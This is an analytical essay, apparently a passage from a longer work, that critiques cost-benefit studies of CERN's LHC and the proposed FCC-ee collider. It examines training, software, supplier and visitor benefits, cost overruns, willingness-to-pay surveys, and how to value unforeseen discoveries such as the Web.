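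The FCC-ee economists used a larger survey, of about 2,600 people, and estimated a more cautious premium of 2% to 10% for an average stay of almost four years. They counted only people up to the age of 30. A few percent is a modest return on four years of demanding work, but most of these people would otherwise have trained somewhere else, so the relevant benefit is only what they gained beyond what that other training would have given them.

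The range of pay premiums is also wide. If the estimate of 4.99 billion francs reflects a premium of 6%, the middle of the range, then a premium of 2% would reduce it by 3.3 billion and eliminate most of the surplus. The estimate is even more uncertain because some of this extra pay would arrive near the end of the century, when the last trainees retire.

### Papers, software and visitors

Scientific papers have no useful market price, so the economists value them by the cost of the time spent producing them. If a physicist spends 200 hours on a paper and earns 50 francs an hour, the paper is valued at 10,000 francs. By this method, the LHC physicists' own papers were worth exactly as much as their salaries, so Florio and colleagues left both out of the calculation. They counted only later papers by outsiders, citations and downloads, which they valued at 0.28 billion euros in total.

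Schopper, who ran CERN from 1981 to 1988 and oversaw the building of the LHC's predecessor, objects that a result's value has nothing to do with how long it took or what the scientists earned. Valuing results that way would make a discovery such as the Higgs boson worth more if the physicists had worked more slowly. Counting citations doesn't solve the problem. Schopper recalls a laboratory that did very well in a comparison because other scientists kept citing one of its results, which was wrong. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper attracted few citations for years. Schopper notes that knowledge, the main purpose of the LHC, makes up less than 2% of the calculated benefits, and concludes that the method can't measure it.

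Florio and colleagues would largely agree. They say that this term covers only what papers are worth to other scientists, and that existence value is meant to cover what the knowledge is worth to everyone else. They could also say that the amount was too small to matter for the LHC, but in the FCC-ee study it is 2.81 billion francs, or 71% of the surplus. The FCC-ee economists expect the project to produce 34,000 to 38,000 papers and similar products directly, and more than half a million others to build on them by 2083. They also leave existence value out of the NPV, so their total values the knowledge only by the time spent writing.

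The software estimate has a different weakness: it assumes that each outside organisation using a program would otherwise have to pay the full cost of developing it, apart from whatever the organisation contributed itself. CERN gives away programs such as GEANT4, which simulates how particles pass through matter and is used by hospitals, space agencies and companies. Developing GEANT4 cost about 44 million francs up to 2013. The FCC-ee economists expect the new collider's experiments to produce something comparable and assume that about 125 outside organisations would use it. That comes to about 5.5 billion francs in avoided costs, and continued development brings the total to 7.4 billion, or 4.38 billion after discounting.

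The 125 organisations would probably not each write the same program. Some would share the work, some would buy a commercial product, and others would keep using GEANT4. If they all wrote one program together, the saving would be about 44 million francs instead of 5.5 billion. The actual saving is probably between these figures, since organisations don't always cooperate and free software attracts users who would never have paid for it. The software benefit is larger than the surplus, so removing it would make the NPV slightly negative.

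Florio and colleagues made a more careful assumption about ROOT, another LHC program, which analyses large amounts of data. They estimated that each outside user saved 1,500 euros a year on a commercial licence. But they mention that a free alternative exists, and anyone who would otherwise have used it saved nothing.

Visitors account for 2.13 billion francs of the FCC-ee's benefits. The economists attribute 5.5 million visits to the project over 40 years, out of almost 19 million to CERN as a whole, and value them by what visitors spend on travel and in the area, plus the value of their travelling time. Before discounting, this comes to about 825 francs per visit. People who give up 825 francs in money and time for a visit presumably think it is worth at least that much, but the economists don't count what they give up as a cost. The net benefit is what the visit is worth to them beyond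 that amount, and it could be much less than 825 francs.

Online audiences add another 0.10 billion francs, based on the time they spend. The LHC study valued news coverage the same way. Half a billion people spending two minutes each on LHC news, at 17 euros an hour, comes to about 280 million euros.

### What happens if the collider costs more

The FCC-ee's surplus of 3.95 billion francs is about 20% of its total cost, so if the benefits stay the same, a rise of that size in all costs, including salaries, would wipe it out. If only the investment goes over budget, an overrun of 39% would wipe out the surplus, which is only slightly more than the average overrun of 36% for tunnels in Flyvbjerg's data.

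The calculated benefits might not stay the same if costs overran, because the supplier benefit depends on how much CERN spends. That benefit is 0.94 francs per franc of investment, so if it rose in proportion to spending, it would offset almost all of an overrun in the calculation. The table compares this with the assumption that benefits stay fixed, using overruns from the reference classes discussed earlier.

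| Overrun in investment | NPV if benefits stay fixed | NPV if supplier benefits rise too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.95 billion | 3.95 billion |
| 20% (top of CERN's range) | 1.92 billion | 3.83 billion |
| 36% (tunnels) | 0.29 billion | 3.74 billion |
| 54% (all except standardised types) | −1.54 billion | 3.63 billion |
| 120% (nuclear power) | −8.25 billion | 3.23 billion |

Under the second assumption, the NPV would become negative only if investment reached more than seven times the estimate, and a sensible test of a project should be easier to fail than that.

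The results are even stranger for individual contracts. An extra franc spent on a high-technology order would bring suppliers 3.06 francs of profit, or about 2.7 francs after five years of discounting. If CERN paid one franc more for a magnet, the net present value would therefore rise by about 1.7 francs, which is the discounted profit minus the extra franc spent.

Suppliers learn nothing from most overruns, such as those caused by bad rock in the tunnel or a rise in the price of metal for the magnets. The column with fixed benefits is therefore the better guide. Even that column may be too optimistic, because large overruns usually bring delays, during which CERN and its partners have to keep paying staff.

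Other benefits in the calculation also rise with spending. The training benefit grows with the number of young people the project employs, and the value of papers grows with scientists' hours and pay. Together with supplier profits, these make up 72% of the FCC-ee's benefits. Most of the calculated return therefore depends on how much money and labour go into the project, and very little depends on the detectors' results.

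### Shared overheads and an old tunnel

The LHC was one of several projects at CERN, so its true cost is hard to define. Florio and colleagues counted only 10% of CERN's general administrative and technical overheads as part of that cost. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the Large Hadron Collider to 2025 and beyond* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2015), an earlier version of the study, explains that CERN would have had most of these expenses even without the LHC.

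They also tested higher shares and found that the NPV stays positive up to 75%. Schopper, however, writes that a 75% share would raise the cost by several billion euros and change the picture considerably, so the uncertainty is about as large as the NPV itself.

Florio and colleagues and Schopper are both right about the arithmetic. Raising the LHC's share of CERN's overheads from 10% to 75% uses up the whole net benefit of 2.9 billion euros, which implies that the overheads total about 4.5 billion and that every ten percentage points cost about 0.45 billion. They disagree about how likely a high share is. By Florio and colleagues' reasoning, 75% is far too high, so their result looks safe. Schopper sees the LHC as so closely tied to the rest of CERN that any division of the overheads is partly arbitrary.

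Florio and colleagues assume a larger CERN without the LHC when they allocate costs than when they allocate benefits. They assume that CERN would still have needed 90% of its overheads without the LHC, yet they attribute to the LHC 80% of CERN's visitors and 85% of its trainees from 2008 onwards. A CERN with 90% of its overheads would presumably also have had quite a few trainees and visitors. The FCC-ee economists are more consistent about visitors, since they count only those the new machine would attract, but their personnel costs leave out overheads altogether.

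Schopper's other example is the tunnel that the LHC took over from LEP, the previous collider. Florio and colleagues treated it as a sunk cost, meaning money already spent that no later decision could recover. That was correct for judging whether to build the LHC, but part of LEP's cost was a cost of the LHC. Schopper, who was in charge at the time, explains that LEP needed a ring of only 20 to 22 km, and that CERN made it 27 km so that a proton collider could use it later. The longer route took about 5 km of the tunnel through bad rock under the Jura mountains, where water broke in and delayed the project by about a year.

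The LHC's ratio of 1.2 and its 18% overrun are therefore of little use in judging a project that has to dig its own tunnel. The FCC-ee's costs include a tunnel, and the economists estimate that it and other reusable equipment would be worth 2.48 billion francs to the FCC-hh. They sensibly leave this value out of their main result because nobody has decided to build the FCC-hh. Anyone who adds it to the FCC-ee's benefits must also add it to the FCC-hh's costs to avoid counting it twice across the programme.

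### What would happen without the FCC-ee

Every figure in the FCC-ee study is the difference between a future in which CERN builds the FCC-ee and a counterfactual in which the LHC stops in about 2040 and CERN runs its smaller machines without a new collider.

A cost-benefit analysis doesn't normally need to describe how else the money could be spent, because the costs are supposed to reflect the value of those other uses. If an engineer earns 100,000 francs, economists assume that she would produce about that much value in another job. But this works only if the other job has no spillovers. If she would have trained younger colleagues and helped her employer's suppliers there too, 100,000 francs understates what society gives up when she works at CERN.

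There is some evidence that other projects have similar effects on suppliers. Florio and colleagues collected estimates of the extra sales or economic activity per unit of spending. These range from 1.2 to 3 for CERN and from 1.5 to 4.5 for the European Space Agency. The estimate is 2.1 for NASA's space programmes and 3.03 for the John Innes Centre, a British plant research institute. Some researchers asked companies and others modelled the wider economy, so the exact ranking means little. But the figures give no reason to think that colliders have an unusual effect on suppliers.

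The surplus disappears if other spending would produce 41% of the supplier benefits attributed to the FCC-ee. That could easily happen if governments would otherwise spend the money on satellites or fusion research, but it is less likely if they would return it to taxpayers or use it for pensions.

The FCC-ee economists recognise part of this problem. They estimate that building and running the collider would support about 800,000 person-years of employment, but they leave this figure out of the NPV because it only shows where the money would go. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* concedes that the collider's ordinary economic effects would be no larger than those of any other project of the same size. It argues that the spillovers would be greater than usual because few projects attract so many visitors or require so much new technology. That may be true, but to show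 it, the economists would need to measure the same effects for a comparable project.

Some of CERN's less tangible benefits may be harder to replace. CERN's founders wanted it to bring European countries together after the Second World War, and Schopper recalls a dinner there in 1985 that helped American and Soviet negotiators get past a deadlock. CSIL's *Socio-economic Impact Assessments of CERN Activities* lists science diplomacy as one of the ways CERN produces value, but neither the LHC nor the FCC-ee calculation includes a monetary value for it.

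### A surplus that ignores the physics

If the studies' estimates are right, the FCC-ee would repay its cost through training, technology and the other benefits they count, even if nobody ever found a use for its discoveries. The discoveries would then come at no net cost, as what Florio and colleagues call "an extra bonus for future generations". A finance minister who accepted the figures would not need to predict what the collider might discover.

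The total benefits in these studies can't be treated as minimums, because the supplier and software estimates are probably too high, perhaps by a lot. Correcting either one could eliminate the surplus. The training estimate may also be too high. Florio and colleagues were cautious in several places, and the FCC-ee economists left out benefits that may turn out to be real, but that caution may not offset the overestimates.

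Even a reliable surplus would not help much in choosing between colliders. Florio and colleagues forecast citations by assuming that the LHC would find nothing important after the Higgs boson, but a major discovery would have changed their total only slightly. The FCC-ee's figures would be almost the same whether it found a new particle or confirmed the Standard Model. If two designs had the same price, the one with more high-technology contracts and more students would score higher, even if the other was much more likely to discover something.

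A negative NPV would not prove that the FCC-ee is a bad investment either, because the total leaves out the value of its discoveries. It would show how much those discoveries must be worth for the project to break even. With the LHC study's profit margin, the shortfall is 4.36 billion francs in today's terms. To cover it, the knowledge and all its future uses would need to be worth a single payment of about 12 francs to each of the roughly 380 million adults in CERN's member states.

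## What people would pay for knowledge with no known use

Twelve francs is a small enough sum that economists can ask people whether they would pay it. They have asked the public similar questions about the LHC and the FCC, and the surveys show that most people would pay something. CERN reports that people in its member states value the FCC at twenty times its cost, but that factor doesn't follow from the amounts CERN has published, and those amounts depend heavily on how the surveyor asks.

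### Value without use

Existence value is what people would pay for something to exist, or to be known, apart from any use they make of it. The idea comes from environmental economics. For example, someone who will never see a blue whale may still give money to save the species. Florio and colleagues extended the idea from preserving things already known to exist to discovering new ones, such as the Higgs boson.

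Existence value covers only what people would still pay for a discovery if they were sure that nobody would ever find a use for it. It excludes a visitor's enjoyment of a day at CERN, which economists count separately as a use value. It also excludes what a taxpayer would pay for possible later uses, such as a medical treatment, which the LHC study set to zero. Few people separate these motives neatly, and Florio and colleagues accept that survey answers may include some hope of later uses. In the FCC survey, over 80% of people thought CERN's research both advances our understanding of the universe and helps to improve the quality of life.

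Knowledge is a public good because one person can learn about the Higgs boson without leaving less for others to learn, and nobody can keep others from sharing that knowledge. Its total value is therefore the sum of what everyone would pay for it. In standard theory, a government should provide a public good if that sum covers the cost, which can happen even if each person would pay very little.

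Since nobody sells this kind of knowledge to the public, economists have no price to observe. They can use a survey method called contingent valuation instead. The surveyor describes the good and a way of paying for it, such as a tax, then asks people how much they would pay or whether they would pay a stated amount. The method is called contingent because the answers depend on the imagined situation.

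The method became prominent after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when economists used it to put a dollar value on the loss to Americans who would never visit the damaged Alaskan coast. In 1993, a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow reviewed the method for the US agency NOAA and concluded that careful surveys could give courts a reasonable starting point for assessing damages. The panel recommended interviewing a representative sample face to face, asking a yes-or-no question as in a referendum, and reminding people what else they could do with the money.

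### Two euros a year for the LHC

Florio and colleagues collected 1,027 questionnaires from university students in Milan, Paris, Exeter and A Coruña in 2014 and 2015. Almost two-thirds of the students were in the humanities or social sciences. Each read a one-page summary of the LHC's Wikipedia article and answered 28 questions. The estimate uses the answers to one question, which asked how much the student would pay each year for 30 years towards LHC research. The choices were nothing, 50 cents, 1 euro or 2 euros, and 73% chose a positive amount.

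To turn this into a total, Florio and colleagues assumed that 73% of graduates aged 18 to 74 in CERN's member states would also pay, and that nobody without a degree would. They added 21% for people in other countries. In their simulation, the yearly payment ranged from 10 cents to 2 euros, with 2 euros the most likely. The average is about 1.37 euros a year, or 41 euros over 30 years, so the total of 3.2 billion euros corresponds to about 78 million people.

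The 2-euro cap and the zero for non-graduates were both cautious assumptions. However, Florio and colleagues added up the 30 payments without discounting them, because they held that existence value arises at a single moment. The students were thinking of payments spread over 30 years, which at the study's own 3% discount rate are worth about 20 times one payment, not 30. Discounting them would cut existence value to about 2.1 billion euros and the LHC's net present value from 2.9 billion to 1.8 billion.

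Schopper calls the treatment of existence value one of the main uncertainties in the NPV, and it does determine whether the NPV is positive. But without existence value, the benefits fall short of the costs by only 0.3 billion euros, so a tenth of its estimated value would close the gap. If the estimates of the other benefits are right, the LHC breaks even as long as those 78 million people would each pay about 13 cents a year. The greater risk is that those other estimates are wrong, since an error of a few percent in the value of training would be as large as the gap.

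### The FCC survey and the factor of twenty

The FCC survey sampled the general public, which in one respect brought it closer to what the NOAA panel wanted. Giffoni and colleagues from CSIL, CERN and the University of Milan describe it in *Public Support and Ideological Resistance to Large-Scale Research Infrastructures* (2026). Of the 10,448 people surveyed in nine countries, 66% supported a new collider at CERN and 34% would pay nothing for it.

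The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* gives some of the median amounts that people surveyed would pay. Among CERN's member states, the median ranged from 2 francs a year in France to 20 in Switzerland. Among non-members, it ranged from zero in Japan to 24 francs in the United States. CERN multiplied an estimated yearly payment by the 380 million adults in its member states and by 30 years, and concluded that the total is 20 times the FCC's cost.

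Neither of those member-state medians comes close to that result. At 2 francs a year the total is about 23 billion francs, and at 20 francs it is 228 billion. Even these totals overstate the project's value relative to its cost, because they are undiscounted while the cost of 20.0 billion is discounted at 2.8%. The table discounts the payments at the same rate.

| Yearly payment per adult | Total over 30 years | Discounted total | Multiple of cost |
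|---|---|---|---|
| 2 francs (French median) | 23 billion | 15 billion | 0.8 |
| 10 francs | 114 billion | 76 billion | 3.8 |
| 20 francs (Swiss median) | 228 billion | 153 billion | 7.6 |
| 52 francs | 593 billion | 398 billion | 20 |

If everyone in the member states would pay as much as the typical Swiss person, the total would still be less than eight times the cost. At the French median, the total would not cover the cost. The feasibility study also states that the public value in the member states is higher than CERN's annual budget of 1.4 billion francs "in all observed cases". That budget comes to 3.7 francs per adult, which is more than the French median.

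CERN may have used means, which can be much higher than medians because a few large answers pull them up. In Japan, the median was zero and the mean was 10 francs. The mean is the right figure for calculating a total, since the total is the mean times the number of people, but it is more easily inflated by people who name large sums they will never have to pay. The median is a better guide to how a vote would go. CERN's documents don't specify which it multiplied, and it may have used neither directly. *Results of the socio-economic impact study*, a presentation by Gutleber, Alix and colleagues (2024), mentions a model based on people's awareness of CERN and the FCC and on each country's GDP per person.

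The most likely source of the problem is a mix-up over which countries the total covers. CERN's summary *FCC Socio-economic benefits* (March 2024) puts the discounted value at 319 billion francs "in the CERN Member States alone". It gives costs of 21.2 billion and says the value is 20 times as large, but those figures give a ratio of 15. To reach 319 billion, every adult would have to pay at least 28 francs a year, more than even the American median. Three months later, Gutleber and colleagues gave 110 billion for the member states, and 320 billion only after adding associate and observer states.

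The June version is more plausible. It implies roughly 10 francs a year per adult in the member states, between the French and Swiss medians. The United States, an observer, has about 260 million adults, who at 24 francs a year for 30 years would account for 187 billion of the 210 billion difference. If that reading is right, the March summary included money from other countries in the member states' total, and the feasibility study repeated the resulting factor a year later. The member states' 110 billion is just over five times the cost. The remaining gap between 15 and 20 may come from an older cost estimate.

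By June 2026, CERN was making the weaker claim in its brochure that people see the Future Circular Collider (FCC) as worth more than its annual cost to the member states.

The feasibility study rightly keeps all of this out of the NPV, because people's answers depend on what they know about the project, including its costs and likely benefits. Someone who would pay 10 francs because the collider trains engineers is valuing something the economists have already counted. CERN's *Society benefits from investing in particle physics* reports that the upgrade to the HL-LHC returns about 1.8 francs for every franc invested, but that figure does include the upgrade's value as a public good. It therefore doesn't show that the upgrade is a better investment than the FCC-ee, which has a ratio of 1.20.

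### How far to trust the answers

People answering a survey don't have to pay the amount they state, so they may overstate it. In 2005 the economist James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that compared stated and actual payments. In the median comparison the stated amount was 35% higher, and in a few it was many times higher. Defenders of contingent valuation, such as the economist Richard Carson, reply that people answer more honestly when they believe the survey could affect a real decision and a real tax. An overstatement of 35% would hardly matter here, because the LHC's existence value could fall by nine-tenths before the NPV turned negative.

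A more serious problem is that the amount people say they would pay can be insensitive to the size of the benefit. In the early 1990s, researchers asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Critics of such surveys concluded that people were expressing general goodwill towards birds, or paying for the pleasant feeling of having helped. Defenders point out that the questionnaire described even the largest number as only about 2% of the bird population, and that many other surveys have found people willing to pay more for larger benefits.

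A surveyor could test this for colliders by asking one group about the FCC-ee alone and another about the FCC-ee and the FCC-hh together. CERN's accounts of the FCC survey mention no such test. Gutleber and colleagues summarise the question as how much it is worth to people "to fund research with an FCC per year", which could mean either machine or both. If people would pay the same 10 francs for one collider, for two or for physics in general, that amount can't be the value they place on the FCC-ee.

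The form of the question matters too. The LHC survey let students choose at most 2 euros a year. In *Willingness-to-Pay for Science as a Public Good*, Florio and Giffoni (2017) asked economics students in Milan a referendum-style question and found that they would pay an average of 23 to 28 euros a year for the LHC's discoveries. Using those averages in place of 1.37 euros would put the LHC's existence value at 54 to 65 billion euros, at least four times the machine's total cost. Florio and colleagues can fairly answer that they set the cap low to be cautious. Still, the method is not very precise if it can produce estimates of either 3 billion or 60 billion euros for the same discoveries, depending on the question and the sample.

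A survey about a single project also makes it easy to forget the alternatives. The same person might offer 10 francs each for a collider, a telescope and a polar research station when asked about them separately, but refuse to pay 30 francs for all three. Some people in the FCC survey thought of alternatives without prompting. According to *Identifying origins of anti-science sentiments for large-scale research projects* (2026), EPJ's summary of the work by Giffoni and colleagues, some of those who would pay nothing preferred medical or climate research, and others wanted the money spent outside research. Defenders of such surveys reply that shoppers face the same limits, since a person who has just bought a car will pay less for a motorcycle. Like the NOAA panel, they recommend reminding people of rival uses for the money before asking what they would pay.

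Many people learn about the project from the survey itself. Only 41% of those in the FCC survey knew of CERN and its mission, so most were putting a price on something the surveyor had just described. The feasibility study acknowledges this information bias and rightly argues that it is unavoidable, because people can't value something they know nothing about. Voters in a referendum also learn much of what they know during the campaign, but a campaign normally has an opposing side, while CERN's own staff helped to run this study.

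### Support for a collider and its worth

The surveys are better evidence of public support than of value. The 66% in nine countries is reasonably consistent with an earlier survey of French taxpayers, *A contingent valuation experiment about future particle accelerators at CERN* (Florio and Giffoni, 2020). In that survey, 51% would accept higher taxes for CERN, and the estimated amount was more than they already paid. Support was stronger among people who already knew about CERN or were interested in science.

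More information would not necessarily win over the rest. Some of the people who would pay nothing couldn't afford to. Others distrusted publicly funded programmes or saw science as elitist, and Giffoni and colleagues found that these "protesters" were often well educated, interested in science and better off than average. Economists often drop such answers, reasoning that someone who rejects the idea of the tax has not really valued the collider at zero. EPJ gives the protesters' share as 18% but doesn't make clear whether that is 18% of all respondents or of those who would pay nothing. Dropping them would raise the average payment by about 22% in the first case and 7% in the second. But dropping them would be a mistake if a government wants to know how many people oppose the project.

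The surveys are most useful for testing whether a small payment is plausible. The shortfall of 4.36 billion francs, which appears when the FCC-ee study uses the LHC study's profit margin, comes to about 60 centimes a year per adult for 30 years. Even the French median is more than three times that. Existence value could therefore still cover the shortfall if people overstated what they would pay by a factor of three, or if only a third of the amount reflected the knowledge itself. This is a much stronger argument for the FCC than the factor of twenty, because it holds even if the survey has large errors.

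The willingness-to-pay argument for the collider would also work for many other projects. Spread over 380 million adults and 30 years, a project that costs 1 billion francs would cost each of them 13 centimes a year, and most people would probably agree to that for a telescope, a research ship or a museum. Governments can't fund everything that people would support at that price. To rank the collider against other projects, a surveyor would have to put them all in the same questionnaire and make people choose between them.

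## Discoveries and uses that nobody can list in advance

Researchers can ask people what they would pay for knowledge with no known use, but can't ask about a use that nobody has thought of yet. Many supporters of colliders consider such uses the best reason to build one, and argue that the search for particles gave the world the Web. The cost-benefit studies assign no value to these unforeseen uses. Decision theorists and statisticians have found ways to reason about outcomes that nobody has listed, and economists have measured the average return on research. Both kinds of work could help a research council that awards thousands of grants, but they are much harder to apply to a single collider.

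### Why a missing outcome differs from an unlikely one

A physicist might give the FCC-ee a one in a thousand chance of revealing what dark matter is made of, and an economist can include that chance in the expected value. But nobody can assign a probability to a discovery or use that nobody has thought of, and leaving it out has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero.

In the autumn of 1895, the German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting with electric discharges in glass tubes. Anyone assessing the work in advance could have listed better measurements of the beams inside the tubes, but not pictures of broken bones, even as a remote possibility, because nobody knew that the tubes gave off rays that pass through flesh. Röntgen noticed the rays that November, and doctors were using them within months.

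Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, points out that a funding agency can assign a probability to the event that the next result will be of a new kind without having to describe that result, even though it can't assign a probability to a specific result it can't conceive of.

The simplest way to use this idea is to add a catch-all category, "something else", to the list of outcomes. Suppose an economist gives the FCC-ee a 90% chance of measurements that agree with the Standard Model, worth 5 billion francs; a 9% chance of a discovery physicists have already thought of, worth 20 billion; and a 1% chance of something else. The first two add 4.5 billion and 1.8 billion to the expected value. If "something else" is worth 10 billion, it adds only 0.1 billion. If it is worth 10 trillion, it adds 100 billion, about 16 times as much as the other two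 combined.

Even if people agree on the probability of an unforeseen discovery or use, that doesn't settle the expected value, because they don't know how much it would be worth. Insurers face a similar problem with unlisted causes of damage, but they know from past claims how large those losses tend to be. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have worked out how a person's choices could reveal the value they place on outcomes they can't describe. That value would reflect how much the person likes or fears surprises, and two finance ministers could reasonably differ about it.

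### Making room for a new possibility

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) consider what people should believe after they become aware of something new. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, evidence rules out some possibilities, and the probabilities of the rest grow in proportion. When the list of possibilities gets longer instead, the old probabilities have to shrink.

Suppose physicists give theory A a 60% chance of being right and theory B a 40% chance. Then someone proposes theory C, which none of them had thought of, and they give it 10%. Under reverse Bayesianism, A and B share the remaining 90% in the same ratio as before, 3 to 2, so A falls to 54% and B to 36%. As a formula, with P₀ for the old probabilities and P₁ for the new ones,

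P₁(A) / P₁(B) = P₀(A) / P₀(B).

This is sensible if learning about C gives no reason to prefer A to B. But if C is a better version of B, physicists who believed in B would move to C, and the probability of A would hardly change. A discovery can also show that something once thought possible never was, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to allow for that.

The more serious difficulty for a collider is that the CERN Council has to decide before anyone has thought of C. People can use the rule to adjust their other beliefs once they have thought of C and given it a 10% probability, but they can't use it to choose that probability.

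### Estimating the chance of something new

The Good-Turing method estimates in advance the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed it during wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

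If a naturalist catches 50 moths belonging to 12 species, four of which appear only once, the estimated chance that the next moth will belong to a new species is 4/50, or 8%. The estimate comes from treating each moth in turn as the last one caught and checking whether its species appears among the other 49. Four of the 50 would have been the first of their species.

The estimate is rough when the sample is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n for n observations. The square root is about 11 percentage points for 50 moths and 14 for 30 observations, roughly the number of colliders ever built. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) adds that without assumptions about how common the various kinds are, no method can estimate the chance of something new with an error that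 is reliably small relative to that chance.

The method also assumes that every observation is an independent draw from the same population, like moths caught in one wood. Physicists build each new collider to explore energies or precisions that earlier ones couldn't reach, which is more like catching moths on another continent. Each particle can be discovered only once, so the method counts every new particle as a kind seen only once, however many colliders physicists build.

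The practical uses of past colliders don't give a reliable probability that the next one will produce a new kind of use, because the result depends on how broadly the analyst defines a kind. If all software is one kind, the Web was not new, since CERN had produced plenty of software before 1989, but if every program is a separate kind, almost everything is new. Even a reliable probability would not measure the value of a new use, which could well be minor.

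Schipper examines a more flexible rule for predicting novelty. After T observations, of which K were of a new kind when they appeared, the chance that the next one will be new is

(αK + θ) / (T + θ).

Here θ reflects how strongly someone expected novelty at the start, and α how much each past surprise leads them to expect more. With four surprises in ten projects, the rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838 (α = 0 and θ = 1) gives 1/11, or 9%. Raising α to 0.5 gives 3/11, or 27%. Schipper shows how to infer α and θ from the bets a person is willing to make, so the result expresses that person's beliefs consistently, but we can't use it to tell which of two people is right.

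The rule also depends on drawing every observation in a similar way. A research council that awards thousands of grants by the same procedure reasonably fits this condition, but CERN chooses a new flagship collider only once every few decades.

### What the Web owed to CERN

Most people who defend colliders by pointing to unexpected benefits rely on history instead of formulas, and the Web is their best example. Tim Berners-Lee took up a fellowship at CERN in 1984 and first worked on computer systems that collect data and control equipment, according to EPS News' *First proposal about WWW from 1989* (2014). In March 1989 he proposed a way to stop CERN from losing track of its information. His boss, Mike Sendall, wrote "Vague but exciting" on a copy that is in CERN's archive.

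Berners-Lee (1989), in *Information Management*, described a laboratory of several thousand people who typically stayed for two years and took their knowledge with them when they left. He wrote that discussions of the future LHC often ended with someone asking how they would ever keep track of such a large project. He proposed linking documents across a network, in a system that had to work on different types of computer and grow without central control.

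CERN gave Berners-Lee more than a salary. It had the problem he was trying to solve on a large scale, and its mix of computers forced him to design something general. He left out copyright enforcement and data security because CERN valued sharing information more than keeping it secret. In April 1993 CERN put the web software in the public domain. Gopher, a rival system from the University of Minnesota, was more popular at the time, but it lost ground after the university announced fees for some users.

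Colliders helped to create the problem, because thousands of physicists came to CERN to work on LEP, which started up in the summer of 1989, and the LHC was going to be larger still. But other large organisations had the same problem, and Berners-Lee called CERN a miniature model of the rest of the world in a few years' time. Apple was already selling a program for linking notes, researchers had held two conferences on linked text, and the US Department of Defense had begun to require linked electronic manuals from its suppliers.

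Berners-Lee gave a rough estimate of when alternatives to the Web might appear: "In 10 years, there may be many commercial solutions". If he was right, CERN brought the Web forward by up to ten years. At a discount rate of 3%, getting a constant, permanent benefit ten years sooner is worth 1 − 1/1.03^10, or 26% of its total value. If someone else would have built it within three years, the figure is 8%. The commercial versions might also have been closed, expensive and incompatible, in which case CERN's contribution was larger and has lasted longer.

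Even 8% of the value of the Web would probably pay for every collider ever built. This is a strong argument that funding CERN was worthwhile, but a weaker one that funding the FCC will be, because the FCC's return depends on how often inventions like the Web occur. The five best-known particle physics laboratories (CERN, Fermilab and SLAC in the United States, DESY in Germany and KEK in Japan) have existed for a combined total of about 317 years and produced one invention as valuable as the Web. At that rate, a laboratory would have roughly a one in ten chance of producing another in 35 years, about the time from the 2028 decision to the end of the FCC-ee's run.

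A rate based on one event is very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the chance runs from 0.3% to 46%, and even that may be too optimistic, because nobody would be counting laboratories if the Web had started elsewhere. CERN would still have thousands of people and many difficult computing problems without the FCC-ee, so the relevant number is how much the FCC-ee would add to the chance, which must be smaller than the chance itself.

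### When the discovery itself was useful

Electromagnetism is a better precedent for the value of a discovery. In 1831 Michael Faraday showed that a changing magnetic field produces an electric current, and about fifty years later companies were using the effect to generate electricity for city streets. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of 1865 predicted electromagnetic waves, Heinrich Hertz produced them in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi was sending radio signals by the middle of the 1890s. Engineers couldn't have designed these technologies without the new knowledge. But the world might not have waited long for Faraday's discovery without him, because the American physicist Joseph Henry found the same effect independently at about the same time.

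General relativity took longer to become useful. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, and the first satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) went up in 1978. Their clocks run about 38 millionths of a second a day faster than clocks on the ground. Light travels 11 km in 38 millionths of a second, so the system would soon be useless without a correction. The theory was certainly convenient for GPS but perhaps not essential, though Jones and Summers (2022) call it an essential tool in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*. On a test satellite launched in 1977, engineers left the correction off for about three weeks and measured the drift, which was close to the prediction. Without the theory, the drift would have puzzled them, but they could still have corrected the clocks.

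People can also make currents, radio waves and X-rays with modest equipment. Making a Higgs boson takes a machine that costs billions, and the particle decays after about 10⁻²² seconds. Hospitals use positrons in scanners, and geologists use muons, heavier relatives of the electron, to look inside volcanoes. But physicists discovered both particles in cosmic rays in the 1930s, and the positrons in hospitals come from ordinary radioactive decay. The tau (a still heavier relative of the electron), the gluon, the W and Z bosons, the top quark and the Higgs boson all first appeared at colliders, and none of them has a practical use so far.

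Supporters can fairly answer that the oldest of these discoveries is only about fifty years old, and that a better theory could be useful even if the particle isn't. A supporter of Maxwell's work on electromagnetic waves could have made much the same argument in 1865. But so far there is more evidence of useful by-products than of uses for the particles themselves.

By-products such as the Web or better superconducting wire come from the difficulty of the work and the people it brings together. They usually appear within a few years and don't depend on what the detectors find, so another difficult project might produce them too. Economists already count some of them as supplier profits and free software, so adding the Web argument to their estimates risks counting the same benefit twice. A use for a new particle, by contrast, could come only from a project that discovered the particle.

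### Counting the failures

The Web, radio and GPS are familiar because they succeeded. Suppose a government funds 100 projects at 1 million francs each, one returns 60 million, and the other 99 return nothing. A history of the successful project would show a return of 60 francs for every franc spent, but the government lost 40 million overall. Jones and Summers make the same criticism of the case studies used to value research. The classic one, on hybrid corn, found a return of $7 per dollar, but economists rarely study crop research that failed.

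A fairer test starts with the spending and measures what resulted from it. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, applied this test to the American space programme, which is at least as famous for its spin-offs as CERN. They used the rivalry with the Soviet Union to identify spending that had little to do with local economic conditions. Manufacturing output, employment and investment rose in space-related industries, but the programme's wider economic effects were modest. In an account of the work by Florida State University (2026), Kantor says that people have treated the Moon landing as "a kind of economic miracle". One programme can't settle the matter for colliders, but it shows that a large, difficult project with well-known spin-offs need not transform an economy.

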